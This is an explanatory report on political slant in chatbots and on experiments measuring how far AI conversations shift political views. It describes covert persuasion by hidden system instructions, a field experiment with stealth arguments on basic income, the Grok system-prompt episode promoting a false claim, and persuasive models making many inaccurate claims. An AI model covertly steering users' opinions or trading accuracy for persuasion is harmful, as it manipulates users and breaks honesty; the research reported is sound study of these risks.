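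Perceived slant is the right measure if the concern is what users will take from an answer, but it can't show whether the answer is wrong, and it may penalise thoroughness. Poole-Dayan and her co-authors compared seven models and found that those covering more views tended to seem more slanted, with a correlation of −0.41. With only seven models, chance could easily produce a figure like that. If the pattern is real, a company could make its chatbot look neutral by leaving out unpopular views.

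Even the direction of a single chatbot's slant can be uncertain. In a late-summer 2025 round of the same research, which Hall describes in Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, Americans rated Grok as the most left-wing model. In May 2026, the company Forum AI tested four chatbots on news questions. Grok's biased answers mostly favoured the right, while those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini mostly favoured the left, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026). Grok may have changed between the two tests, or the two sets of questions may have produced answers with different slants.

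Some of the models' political preferences also don't fit on a left-right scale. For *Whose Side Are You On?*, Osman, Kutlu and colleagues (2026) had nine models react to 4,600 posts by politicians from 23 countries, partly by writing replies as if on social media. Most of the models tended to support posts by Ukrainian politicians and oppose those from Russia's ruling party. Users in Kyiv and Moscow would probably disagree about whether this is bias.

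### Training

Some of the slant comes from post-training. Barmettler's review cites a 2025 study by Faulborn and co-authors, in which models started near the political centre and moved left when developers trained them to follow instructions. It also cites 2023 research by Santurkar and co-authors, in which training on human ratings shifted models towards the opinions of liberal, higher-income people. Neither finding means that anyone intended the shift. Penn Mediated's *LLM Civic Discourse*, a primer on chatbots and politics, mentions research in which training models to be truthful also made them lean left.

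Post-training also affects how many views an answer contains. Before post-training, a model gives varied answers when asked the same question repeatedly. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* found that post-training replaces these with longer answers that each combine the content of several. Users may therefore see more views in a single conversation, even as answers vary less between conversations.

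The effect of a developer's nationality is less clear. Penn Mediated reports that models tend to share the ideology of the place they come from, but Barmettler found no difference by country of origin in models' positions on the Swiss questionnaire. His result may not carry over to other topics, since the Chinese government has little reason to be sensitive about a Swiss minimum wage.

### Instructions and the Grok episode

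A company can change a chatbot's answers much faster by editing its system prompt than by retraining it. On 14 May 2025, xAI's chatbot Grok began responding to unrelated questions on the social network X, including some about baseball, with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa, the false claim that white South Africans are the victims of an organised campaign of killing. xAI said someone had changed Grok's system prompt without authorisation, instructing it to give a particular response on a political topic. The company promised tighter controls and began publishing Grok's system prompts.

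Grok brought up a fringe claim with users who had not asked about it, and people noticed quickly because the remarks were so out of place. An instruction that applied only when someone asked about South Africa would have been much harder to spot. The episode doesn't show whether any readers came to find the claim more acceptable, and some may have found it less acceptable because it appeared as a malfunction.

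System prompts can also reduce slant. In the study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, a short instruction to be neutral made the answers seem less left-leaning, particularly to Republicans. But users who can't see the prompt can't tell which kind of instruction the chatbot was given.

### Sources that chatbots look up

Many chatbots search the web before answering, so publishers also influence the answers. NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, audited seven chatbots' answers about the American midterm elections, and Politico published the audit in September 2026. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one partisan site that looked like a local newspaper. Only one answer identified such a site as partisan. NewsGuard has an interest in the result because it sells labels meant to solve this problem, but anyone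 could check whether a link leads to a partisan site.

Forum AI tested chatbots on more than 3,100 questions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). The chatbots cited state-controlled outlets such as Russia's RT in 35% of answers on foreign policy, and the figure for ChatGPT was 51%. Dan Schneider of the Media Research Center, a conservative watchdog, complained to Fox News that chatbots rely disproportionately on left-wing media.

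The way a political party publishes its message can also affect how well chatbots present it. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* describes a study in which chatbots gave a more coherent account of the Republicans' economic message than of the Democrats'. Its explanation was that models reproduce a message more coherently when a party repeats it consistently in campaign material, official records and the press. If so, a well-organised party could make its position sound more reasonable in chatbot answers even if neither the model nor public support changed.

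### Law

China sets the clearest legal limits. Rules in force since August 2023 require public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines state power or national unity. Under a 2024 technical standard, companies are to check that their models refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5% of a set of permitted ones. The second test is meant to stop companies from avoiding all risk by refusing to discuss politics. Penn Mediated cites research showing that Chinese models refuse political questions more often than models from elsewhere.

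President Trump's July 2025 order on "woke AI" tells US federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It cites diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of an ideology that distorts answers. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them, and they can meet part of the requirement by disclosing documents such as the system prompt. The order doesn't cover chatbots for the public, but a company that wants federal contracts might prefer not to maintain two versions. Hall objected that the administration's push didn't explain how to define or measure ideological bias and could become government censorship.

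### Neutrality and its boundaries

AI companies have set their own rules too. Anthropic says in *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) that it trains Claude to treat different political viewpoints with equal depth and rigour, and that it repeats this instruction in the system prompt. It tests this with prompts from across the political spectrum, and a model would score badly if it defended one position at length but gave the opposing one a single sentence. Claude Opus 4.7 scored 95% and Sonnet 4.6 scored 96%. OpenAI, according to Penn Mediated, says ChatGPT "shouldn't have political bias in any direction" and tries to achieve this through objectivity, while Google has made Gemini more reluctant to discuss politicians and elections at all.

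The companies have a good case for some rule of this kind. Anthropic argues that people should be able to reach their own conclusions without a chatbot steering them, which is hard to dispute for a product whose users hold such different views. The public seems to want this too. In Hall's surveys, Democrats, Republicans and independents all gave their highest ratings to answers that people judged unslanted.

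The published scores are limited evidence that the rules work. Hall points out that Anthropic and OpenAI both used their own models as judges, and that AI judges often reach different verdicts from ordinary Americans. *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) describes a less favorable independent test, a Washington Post analysis in which many models showed clear leanings. ChatGPT most often gave left-leaning arguments, while Gemini gave both sides.

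Rules about balance also cover only some conversations. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a liberal Democrat who wanted to stop Spencer Pratt, a Republican, from winning one of the top two places in a mayoral primary. She asked Claude for strategic options, and it advised her to vote for Karen Bass rather than Nithya Raman. Claude was arguably just helping her pursue a goal she already had, but it was still recommending a candidate. McQue (2026) reports in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* that this was a wider concern before the midterms.

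A more basic objection is that any rule of neutrality must draw a boundary. To test whether a model treats both sides equally, someone must first decide which questions have two sides and what those sides are. The test may leave out views that neither major party holds. Journalists face the same choice when they decide what belongs in Hallin's "sphere of legitimate controversy".

Drawing the boundary of open questions too widely also causes problems. In February 2024 a user asked Gemini whether Elon Musk's memes or Hitler had done more harm to society, and it said that this was for each person to decide. Google soon fixed that answer, but no general rule can settle in advance which questions are open. Refusing to answer draws a boundary too. There is a precedent in American broadcasting, where the Fairness Doctrine required stations from 1949 to 1987 to present contrasting views on controversial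 issues. Critics said that many stations responded by avoiding those issues altogether.

Companies have to set some boundary on which political positions their chatbots will state, but they can choose whether to make it public. Hall wants them to document when a model stays neutral, when it states a conclusion, and how they decided which questions the evidence has settled. That would at least give critics something specific to dispute, which Jay Rosen complained they never had with journalists.

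## How far one conversation with a chatbot changes political views

A chatbot's slant can affect public opinion only if users take something from its answers. Researchers have tested this mostly in online experiments that share one design. Participants rate their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100. A computer then assigns them at random either to a conversation with a chatbot that has instructions to argue for one side, or to a control condition without political persuasion. Afterwards everyone rates the statement again, and the researchers calculate

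effect = (average final rating after persuasion) − (average final rating in the control condition)

Researchers need a control group because people's answers can drift when they face the same question twice. If both groups start at an average of 45, and the group the chatbot tried to persuade ends at 57 while the control group ends at 47, the effect is 10 points, not 12. Because this is an average, it doesn't mean that 10% of people changed sides. Everyone might have moved a little, or a few people a long way.

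### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues), published in *Science* in December 2025, is the largest study of this kind. It included three experiments in the UK, with a total of 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Conversations lasted nine minutes on average, although participants could leave after two exchanges and still be paid.

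Larger models were more persuasive, but not by much. Models trained with ten times as much computing power moved people about 1.6 points more. Post-training could make a bigger difference. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved people 11.8 points and the August 2024 version 8.6, although the two were probably the same size. Grok-3, probably much larger than either, moved people 9.1 points.

The researchers also did their own post-training. They trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest predicted effect. This raised the persuasive effect of a small open-source model, Llama 3.1 8B, from about 6 points to 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o. Post-training increased persuasiveness by up to 51%, but the same method added well under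 a point to commercial models, perhaps because their draft replies were too similar for the choice to matter much. A campaign that can't get a leading company's model to argue its case could still make a free model nearly as persuasive.

The models' instructions also affected how persuasive they were. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible moved people 8.3 points, while those told to concentrate on facts and evidence moved them 10.6 points, or 27% more. Models did worse than when simply told to persuade if they used moral reframing, which appeals to the listener's own values, or deep canvassing, which relies on asking about people's experiences and listening to the answers. Personalisation, which many commentators had feared most, added 0.4 points on average and never more than one point.

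Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found little benefit from tailoring messages to Americans, and no clear benefit from interaction. In the British experiments, by contrast, a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message. But a nine-minute conversation usually contains far more argument than 200 words, so the British comparison can't separate the effect of interaction from the effect of more argument.

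The number of checkable claims a chatbot makes seems to matter a great deal. In the British experiments, each additional claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion, and the number of claims explained 44% of the variation between conditions. If that is the main mechanism, chatbots should out-persuade even people who know the subject well, because people are slowed by having to type. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* with 4,055 people, who weren't told whether their partner was human. The human persuaders were debaters who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and they chose the issues.

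| Persuader | Shift compared with a non-political chat |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 points |
| AI | about 13 points |

The debaters still did worse than the AI after coaching that included practice against it and a tool that showed them what it would have written in their place. They took a minute and a half to write a reply of about 54 words, while the AI produced 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its claims fell from about 37 per conversation to 12, and it did no better than the coached debaters. The restriction also changed the pace and length of the conversation, so this doesn't prove that the number of claims explains the AI's earlier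 advantage. But people's ratings of the AI's arguments, and of how much they had learned, fell much further than their ratings of how well it understood them.

### Persuasion and accuracy

Many of the extra claims were false. Across the 2025 experiments, 81% of claims were accurate, according to an AI fact-checker whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals. But when researchers instructed the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that combining the most persuasive settings would move people 15.9 points on average, and those who initially disagreed 26.5 points. Nearly 30% of the claims in those conversations were inaccurate.

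It isn't clear that the false claims made the models more persuasive. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became no more persuasive, but this is weak evidence because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Perhaps a model that has to produce 25 facts about a narrow topic, such as bus fares, runs out of true ones. The 2026 experiments fit this explanation, since accurate and inaccurate claims were associated with about the same amount of persuasion. They also suggest that listeners are poor at detecting false claims, because the share of a partner's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether people felt that the partner had lied or made things up.

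A developer doesn't have to accept this trade-off. When Hackenburg and colleagues trained open-source models to imitate successful conversations, accuracy rose by 4.9 percentage points and persuasiveness stayed about the same. The danger is greater when a developer rewards only persuasion. For deliberation, accuracy may matter more than the shift in opinion, because citizens who believe different false claims will find it harder to reason together.

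### Candidates and elections

Views of well-known politicians are harder to change. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and co-authors had more than 2,300 Americans exchange three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump in the 2024 election. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that support for the favoured candidate rose by 2 to 3 points on a 100-point scale. The chatbots had more effect on opponents than on existing supporters, and more when they discussed policies than personality. *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion* (Bailey and Torres, 2025) reports that likely Trump voters shifted 3.9 points towards Harris after about six minutes.

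Lin and his co-authors found larger effects before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, where opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. About one person in ten in those countries reported changing how they intended to vote, compared with one in 25 in the United States. They also found that a chatbot's arguments about a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs moved people by more than 10 points. This effect may have been larger because most Americans had presumably thought much less about psychedelics than about Trump.

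Vargiu and Nai compare these results with political advertising, which they say shifts vote choices by less than one percentage point. This comparison is a little generous to the chatbots, because a 3-point rise on a preference scale isn't the same as 3% of voters changing their vote, and people don't give an advertisement six minutes of attention. The participants also knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But knowing this could also have made people more resistant.

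In these experiments too, the chatbots had instructions to stick to facts, and most of their claims were accurate. But across countries and models, the chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones.

### Influence without an instruction to persuade

Most people who ask a chatbot about politics aren't asking it to change their minds. Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) at the University of Washington tested a situation closer to this in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They gave GPT-3.5 hidden instructions that made it liberal, conservative or neutral, then had 299 Democrats and Republicans use it to learn about obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, which is harder to end than ordinary marriage. Participants used the chatbot much like a search engine, and about 81% of their first questions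 asked what the topic was.

On topics that conservatives usually support, Democrats who used the conservative version had about 2.7 times the odds of becoming more conservative in their opinion, compared with Democrats who used the neutral version (model coefficient 0.98). On topics that liberals usually support, the conservative version raised those odds about fourfold in both parties. The liberal version reduced support for the conservative topics. On the liberal topics, it had no more effect than the neutral version, which had itself moved people to the left.

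In a second task, participants acted as mayors and divided a budget. After advice from the conservative version, Democrats cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points. Republicans who consulted the liberal version cut public safety's share by 6.6 points. Just over half of those who used a biased version noticed the bias. They seemed to be influenced as much as those who didn't notice, although the sample was too small to be sure.

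These chatbots still had instructions to take a side. *Hidden Persuaders* (Potter, Lai and colleagues, 2024) instead used three models that favoured Joe Biden but had no instruction to persuade people to support him, and found that five exchanges moved participants towards him. *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026) tested a model's default slant more carefully. In that study, 1,912 Americans read about a 1919 general strike in Seattle and student protests in 1968 that led to the creation of ethnic studies departments. Some read Wikipedia's summaries and others read GPT-4o's, which were factually accurate but framed differently. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, scored from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

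| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia, in SDs |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, default | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The last column gives the effect in standard deviations (SD), which is the difference divided by the SD of the answers. An effect of 0.14 is small. If opinions follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen reader of the default summary would be more liberal than a randomly chosen reader of Wikipedia about 54% of the time. The default summary's effect was too small to detect among liberals, moderates or conservatives separately. The liberal framing moved all three groups, while the conservative framing had a clear effect only on conservatives.

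The experiment used Wikipedia as a baseline, not as a neutral standard, so it can't show which summary was fairer. It does show that a choice of emphasis can shift opinions even when no statement is false and nobody intends the shift.

### How long the effects last

Part of a persuasive conversation's effect lasts for at least a month. Hackenburg and colleagues found that between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's initial effect remained a month later, and in the United States, Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the effect remained.

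The longest follow-up found that most of the persuasive effect had faded. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues again contacted participants from the contest between AI and human experts, 5 to 10 months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. The effect also faded in a separate experiment on charity. People who talked to the AI gave more of a £1 bonus to Save the Children than people who talked to professional fundraisers, but four and a half months later neither group was detectably more generous.

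Some of the effect remained after most of a year, which suggests that participants weren't merely humouring the researchers. But 1.9 points is a small change for a 14-minute conversation. People who use chatbots may return to them every day, however. The press release for the history study, AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, calls its effects "modest" but suggests that they could compound with frequent use. That suggestion is a guess, because the study measured opinions straight after one sitting. The effects of repeated conversations might add up, or each conversation might only restore what had faded since the last.

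### Agreement and acceptability

All these experiments measured participants' opinions, not which opinions they considered acceptable to express in public. The history study came closest in wording because it asked about the appropriateness of strikes, but it did not ask about the appropriateness of publicly defending them.

A further problem is that most of the positions tested were probably already inside the Overton window. For their first experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues picked ten positions with moderate public support, so that opinions could move in either direction. For the later ones, they removed any positions that seemed inappropriate. Both choices are sensible in a study of persuasion.

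Researchers also paid people to talk with a chatbot in private, usually about a topic someone else had chosen. Participants didn't have to defend a new opinion in front of friends, so the studies would have missed an effect that appears only in public, like the one in the Pittsburgh donation experiment.

Changes in private opinion could still lead to changes in norms, but the new opinion must first last until the person has a reason to express it, and the person must be willing to do so. Other people must then notice and conclude that the view is more common or more respectable than they had thought. Much of the effect could disappear at each step. But if many people were already close to expressing the view publicly, as in some of Kuran's cases, a modest rise in private support could set off a much larger public change.

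Conversations could also more directly affect which views people find acceptable. A person who hears a decent argument for a position may still oppose it but stop thinking that only a fool or a bigot could hold it. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports a two-wave experiment with 1,968 people whose main finding, stated in the title, hints at this. People who hold their views less firmly may be more tolerant of the opposite view, but a measure of attitude strength can't show whether they are.

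If rival campaigns use equally persuasive chatbots, many of their effects will cancel out across the population, even if each effect is large. But a default slant in a popular chatbot pushes everyone who asks in the same direction. So if the 0.14 SD effect of an ordinary history summary lasted, and other models shared the slant, it could do more to change what people think others believe than a 13-point shift that both sides can produce.

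## How much political persuasion reaches people in ordinary use

In the persuasion experiments, researchers chose the issue and paid people to discuss it with a chatbot. Outside a study, most people use chatbots for help with things like homework or an email, and politics may never come up. Chatbots' effect on public opinion therefore depends on how many people get political content from them and how much that content changes each person's views.

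### How many people use chatbots for politics

Chatbots are still a minor source of news. According to the Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), the share of people worldwide who use them for news each week rose from 7% to 10% in a year, but only 1% call them their main source. Weekly use is 17% in the youngest age group and 5% in the oldest. It is also above average among people who are very left-wing (16%) or very right-wing (15%), who tend to be more interested in news.

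Among people who use chatbots for news, the most common use is asking follow-up questions (42%), and a third ask whether a news source is reliable. Answers about reliability could affect which outlets users consider respectable, which is more closely related to which opinions are acceptable than most of what chatbots do with news. Of these users, 44% trust news from chatbots, compared with 17% of non-users.

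The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,273 American adults between 12 and 18 October 2026, and only 8% said they were using chatbots for information about the midterm elections (Van Green, 2026, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*). Since roughly half of American adults use chatbots, that is about one chatbot user in six.

### What people ask

In *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, Zu (2026) used language models to classify users' messages in 4.30 million real conversations from 2023 to 2025, which avoids relying on people's memories as surveys do. Political content appeared in 3.9% of the conversations, under a definition broad enough to include a complaint to a government agency or a question about welfare benefits. Most of the political requests were practical. People wanted information, a draft or help with a document far more often than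 they wanted to argue, and only a small minority stated an opinion.

That changed somewhat when the Associated Press called the 2024 presidential election for Donald Trump. Zu compared American conversations just before and just after the call. Americans did not bring up politics much more often afterward, but when they did, they were more likely to take a position, used more emotional language and expressed more extreme views. Conversations in other countries, which Zu used as a check, showed no comparable change.

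People evidently tell chatbots what they think, at least when the stakes seem high. Usually nobody else sees these messages, so unlike similar posts on social media, they can't change which opinions other people believe are common or acceptable.

The conversations came from people who agreed to their release, visited a site for comparing models, or shared them through public links. These people may not resemble ordinary users, so the 3.9% found in these three collections may not hold for AI use in general.

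Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 American conversations with Claude, the company's chatbot, from one week in late September. About 5.75% touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up 0.01%, or about 25 conversations.

Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that the share of Claude use about elections or voting rose to more than 5% on Election Day, roughly ten times the September figure. Anthropic's *Elections and AI in 2024* reports just over 1% in the final weeks of the previous cycle. The table also includes a spring 2026 estimate from *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, an analysis of Anthropic's data published by Free Systems.

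| Period | Conversations counted | Politics | Elections or voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks before the 2024 election | All Anthropic products | – | just over 1% |
| April and May 2026 | US, by main topic | about 0.5% | – |
| Late September 2026 | US, Claude app | 5.75% | 0.51% |
| Election Day 2026 | US, Claude app | about 10% | over 5% |

The rows differ in whom and what they count, so they don't form a proper time series. The 2024 figure includes businesses and programmers who use Claude through their own software, which probably lowers the political share. The spring figure counts only conversations mainly about politics, while the September figure counts any that touch on it, so political use did not rise elevenfold over the summer.

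Eight states with enough spring data held congressional primaries in May, and the political share of conversations there rose by about 20% relative to 22 states that voted later. Only 3% of political conversations ended in advice or a recommendation.

### Shares of conversations are not shares of people

It would be easy to read 0.51% as meaning that one user in 200 asks about elections. Suppose, though, that everyone has 40 conversations a month, and that 0.51% of conversations are about elections. The average user then has 0.2 election conversations a month. If these fall at random, the share of users who have at least one is

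1 − 0.9949⁴⁰ ≈ 0.18

or 18%. If instead a few enthusiasts have ten each and everyone else has none, the share is only 2%. The company's figure is the same in both cases, but the first would expose nine times as many people to a slanted answer.

The political share of conversations also depends on what else people do with the chatbot. A programmer who starts 300 conversations about code lowers that share even if people ask about politics as much as before. A small share of a huge total can still be many conversations. *Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude* gives the example of Facebook, whose executives used to point out that politics was only about 6% of what users saw, but convinced few people that Facebook had no influence on politics.

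### An eight-week field experiment

To find out how much persuasion would get through in everyday use, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot service. It offered web search, voice and file uploads, and ran on two commercial models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota, who used it for four weeks so that they would get accustomed to it. Then the researchers divided 3,160 of them at random into three groups:

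- For 1,422 people, a hidden instruction told the chatbot to argue against their existing view of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.
- Another 1,106 people used the ordinary chatbot throughout.
- The remaining 632 also used the ordinary chatbot, but at the end they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

The hidden instruction limited the chatbot to making its case in a sentence or two, at most once per conversation, and only when the conversation naturally turned to something like jobs, taxes or automation. All participants received $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

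The researchers chose basic income because opinion on it should have been easy to shift. Few Americans have firm views on it, it doesn't divide neatly by party, and a chatbot has many chances to mention it when people ask everyday questions about money. Questions about economic problems made up 1.8% of conversations on the platform, compared with 0.3% for immigration and 0.04% for abortion.

Even so, only a third of the people in the covert group had encountered the topic after five weeks. The researchers then added an economics story to everyone's daily news digest and suggested economic questions on the home page. By the end, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to 60% of the group. They estimate that reaching 60% without those additions would have taken another 11 weeks.

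This also shows why the share of conversations is a misleading guide to the share of people reached. The chatbot mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of the covert group's conversations, and people in that group averaged roughly 65 conversations each. If the mentions had been spread at random, as in the calculation above, about 89% of people would have encountered one. The actual share was much lower because some people encountered several mentions and many encountered none.

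The table compares the covert arguments with the single open conversation.

| Measure | Eight weeks of covert arguments | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in attitude | 0.034 SD | 0.36 SD |
| Shift on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for $1,500 a month | 1 percentage point | 21 percentage points |
| Typical length of the passages on basic income, per conversation | 54 words | 212 words |

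The covert effect was about a tenth as large as the other, with a 95% confidence interval from almost zero to 0.069. None of the seven weekly surveys during the experiment detected an effect, and the estimates showed no sign of growing over time.

### Why rarity is only part of the explanation

An obvious explanation is that too few people received the arguments. Velez and colleagues checked this by dividing the average effect by the difference in exposure. Among people who completed the final survey, the hidden instruction raised the share who had at least one conversation arguing the assigned side by 51 percentage points. (This is lower than the 60% above because sometimes the chatbot mentioned basic income without arguing its side.) So

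effect per person reached = 0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07 SD

This assumes that the instruction had no effect on people who never received the arguments, which seems reasonable. If the covert arguments had less effect only because they were rare, the result should have been close to 0.36. Their rarity accounts for roughly a factor of two, but they were also about five times weaker when people did receive them.

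Their brevity is probably one reason. Laboratory studies suggest that chatbots persuade largely by supplying a lot of information, and a couple of sentences about basic income in an answer about rent supply less than a conversation about basic income would. An earlier test on the same platform supports this explanation. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which had a hidden instruction either to defend social media or to give a balanced account. The instruction was hidden, like the one about basic income, but social media was the main topic of the conversation. The one-sided version moved people 0.17 SD further than the balanced one.

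Timing also matters, because the researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, while a covert argument might have been several weeks old. Among people who had an opening for the topic in the 24 hours before the final survey, the estimated effect per person reached was 0.14 SD, twice the overall figure. This is only suggestive, since these people may have differed in other ways. The researchers had planned another survey four weeks later but cancelled it because the initial effect was so small, so there is no way to know how much of the 0.36 would have lasted. In the social media test, the effect fell to 0.10 SD within three weeks and was undetectable after about nine.

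More exposure did not seem to make people more persuaded either. The researchers used people's conversations from before the experiment to predict how often the chatbot would have a chance to persuade them. The third of participants with the most predicted chances had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the third with the fewest, but they were no more persuaded.

If the total effect is spread evenly over the persuasive conversations people had, it comes to about 0.03 SD per conversation. The top third should then have moved only about 0.03 SD further than the bottom third, a difference too small for this study to rule out. The result is evidence against repetition having a dramatic effect, but a slow build-up remains possible.

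### What users noticed

People in the covert group were slightly more likely than those with the ordinary chatbot to feel that their chatbot was biased (0.12 SD) or trying to persuade them (0.13 SD). They were also less willing to recommend it or keep using it (0.11 SD for each). Velez and colleagues conclude that a company that tried covert persuasion could lose customers, and that pushing harder would make the persuasion easier to detect.

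The commercial penalty is less certain than that suggests. Neither trust in the platform nor the number of messages people sent fell. The message count is weak evidence, because the researchers were paying everyone to keep talking. Stated willingness to keep using a free research platform is also weak evidence. Someone with years of conversations stored in ChatGPT might put up with a faint sense of bias.

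### How far the result generalises

Several features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than usual. The issue was obscure, the payments kept people talking, and the researchers changed the home page to create opportunities for persuasion. Velez and colleagues expect smaller effects on a more polarised issue or in a prominent election.

Other features of the study could have hidden how much a determined company might persuade users. The researchers relied on a short instruction, without training the model to be persuasive or steering its web searches towards biased sources. Participants had used the chatbot for only a month, and they knew they were in a study and might encounter persuasive material. The sample was also about 51% Democratic and 16% Republican.

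The chatbot's instructions were to describe basic income as "one live policy idea in that space", whether it was arguing for or against it. That is close to a claim about the Overton window. A person could reject the chatbot's argument and still conclude that basic income is a respectable thing to propose. The surveys would have missed this effect because they measured whether people supported basic income, not whether they thought others did or considered it an acceptable position to defend.

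### The sceptical case and the replies to it

Nyhan, Pan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* that fears about AI and political persuasion are probably exaggerated. They expect most people to keep consuming little political news, whatever tools they have, and they think it will remain hard to change many people's opinions for long. They think AI is more likely to reinforce people's existing habits than to transform them. Velez worked on both this paper and the field experiment, so the two are not fully independent. But the paper appeared in May 2026, before the experiment started, and the experiment's results could have contradicted it.

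The usage data mostly support the sceptics. Few conversations are about elections, and users ask for a recommendation in very few. The people most likely to use chatbots for news already follow it closely, and politically engaged people tend to be the hardest to persuade.

Contests that hardly anyone follows are an important exception. Anthropic found that people were much more likely to ask Claude to weigh their options, or to choose for them, in judicial races and on ballot measures. A voter with firm views on the president may have none on a county judge. In these contests, people ask for the chatbot's help when they have the least reason to resist it. The field experiment is weak evidence about such cases, because its chatbot had to insert its arguments into conversations about other things.

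Chatbot use is also growing. If chatbots become the normal way to look things up, people who would never look for political news may come across some anyway, and forecasts based on today's share of political conversations could soon be out of date. Political use can also be uneven. Free Systems estimated in advance that politics might reach about 0.7% of Claude conversations in November, while the Election Day figure was 10%, though that figure uses a broader definition and covers a single unusual day.

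Small effects can still matter in a close election, as Velez and colleagues acknowledge. If a quarter of voters use one chatbot, and it switches 1% of them from one candidate to the other, 0.25% of all votes change sides. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by half a percentage point, and some elections are closer than that. But the 1-point change in the experiment was not statistically distinguishable from zero, and it concerned a policy few people had thought about. Getting the same result for a well-known candidate would be harder.

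I think the strongest reply, at least in theory, is that the experiment was designed to test one issue, raised in passing. A chatbot with a general slant doesn't need an opening, because it can frame every answer about politics, at full length, for people who asked the question themselves. Conversations that touched on politics or social issues were more common in the September data (5.75%) than mentions of basic income were in the experiment (3.4%), even though the researchers did their best to create openings for those mentions.

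Velez and colleagues answer that a broad slant would be easier for outsiders to detect, because it would show up across many topics. That is a good reason to doubt that a company could keep a political instruction secret, but it is less reassuring about slants that nobody ordered. Researchers have already measured those in most of the leading models, and detecting them has not removed them. *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* itself makes an exception for governments that control how AI is developed and could build their preferred account of events into the models their citizens use. Such a government would have little need for secrecy, and its citizens might have no other chatbot to switch to.

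## AI that drafts, edits and explains political messages

Unlike a chatbot that argues with its user, one that rewrites the user's comment on a news story can change which opinions seem normal without first persuading anyone. Readers see an opinion slightly different from the writer's own, and usually can't tell that an AI helped write the comment.

Chalmers University of Technology's *MPs are using AI to help write parliamentary motions* describes a study of Sweden and Britain in which almost one in ten motions from 2025–26 contained some AI-assisted text, up from close to zero in 2021–22. The researchers found no significant difference between the two countries or between parties. Their method detects AI-assisted text but can't show whether the assistance changed what the politician argued for.

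### Suggestions that change the writer

Writing assistants can also change the views of the people who use them. *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) describes an experiment in which 1,506 people wrote a post on whether social media is good for society, some with an assistant that suggested text for one side. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) reports that people with the assistant were twice as likely as those writing alone to produce a paragraph that agreed with it, and that their answers to a later survey leaned the same way.

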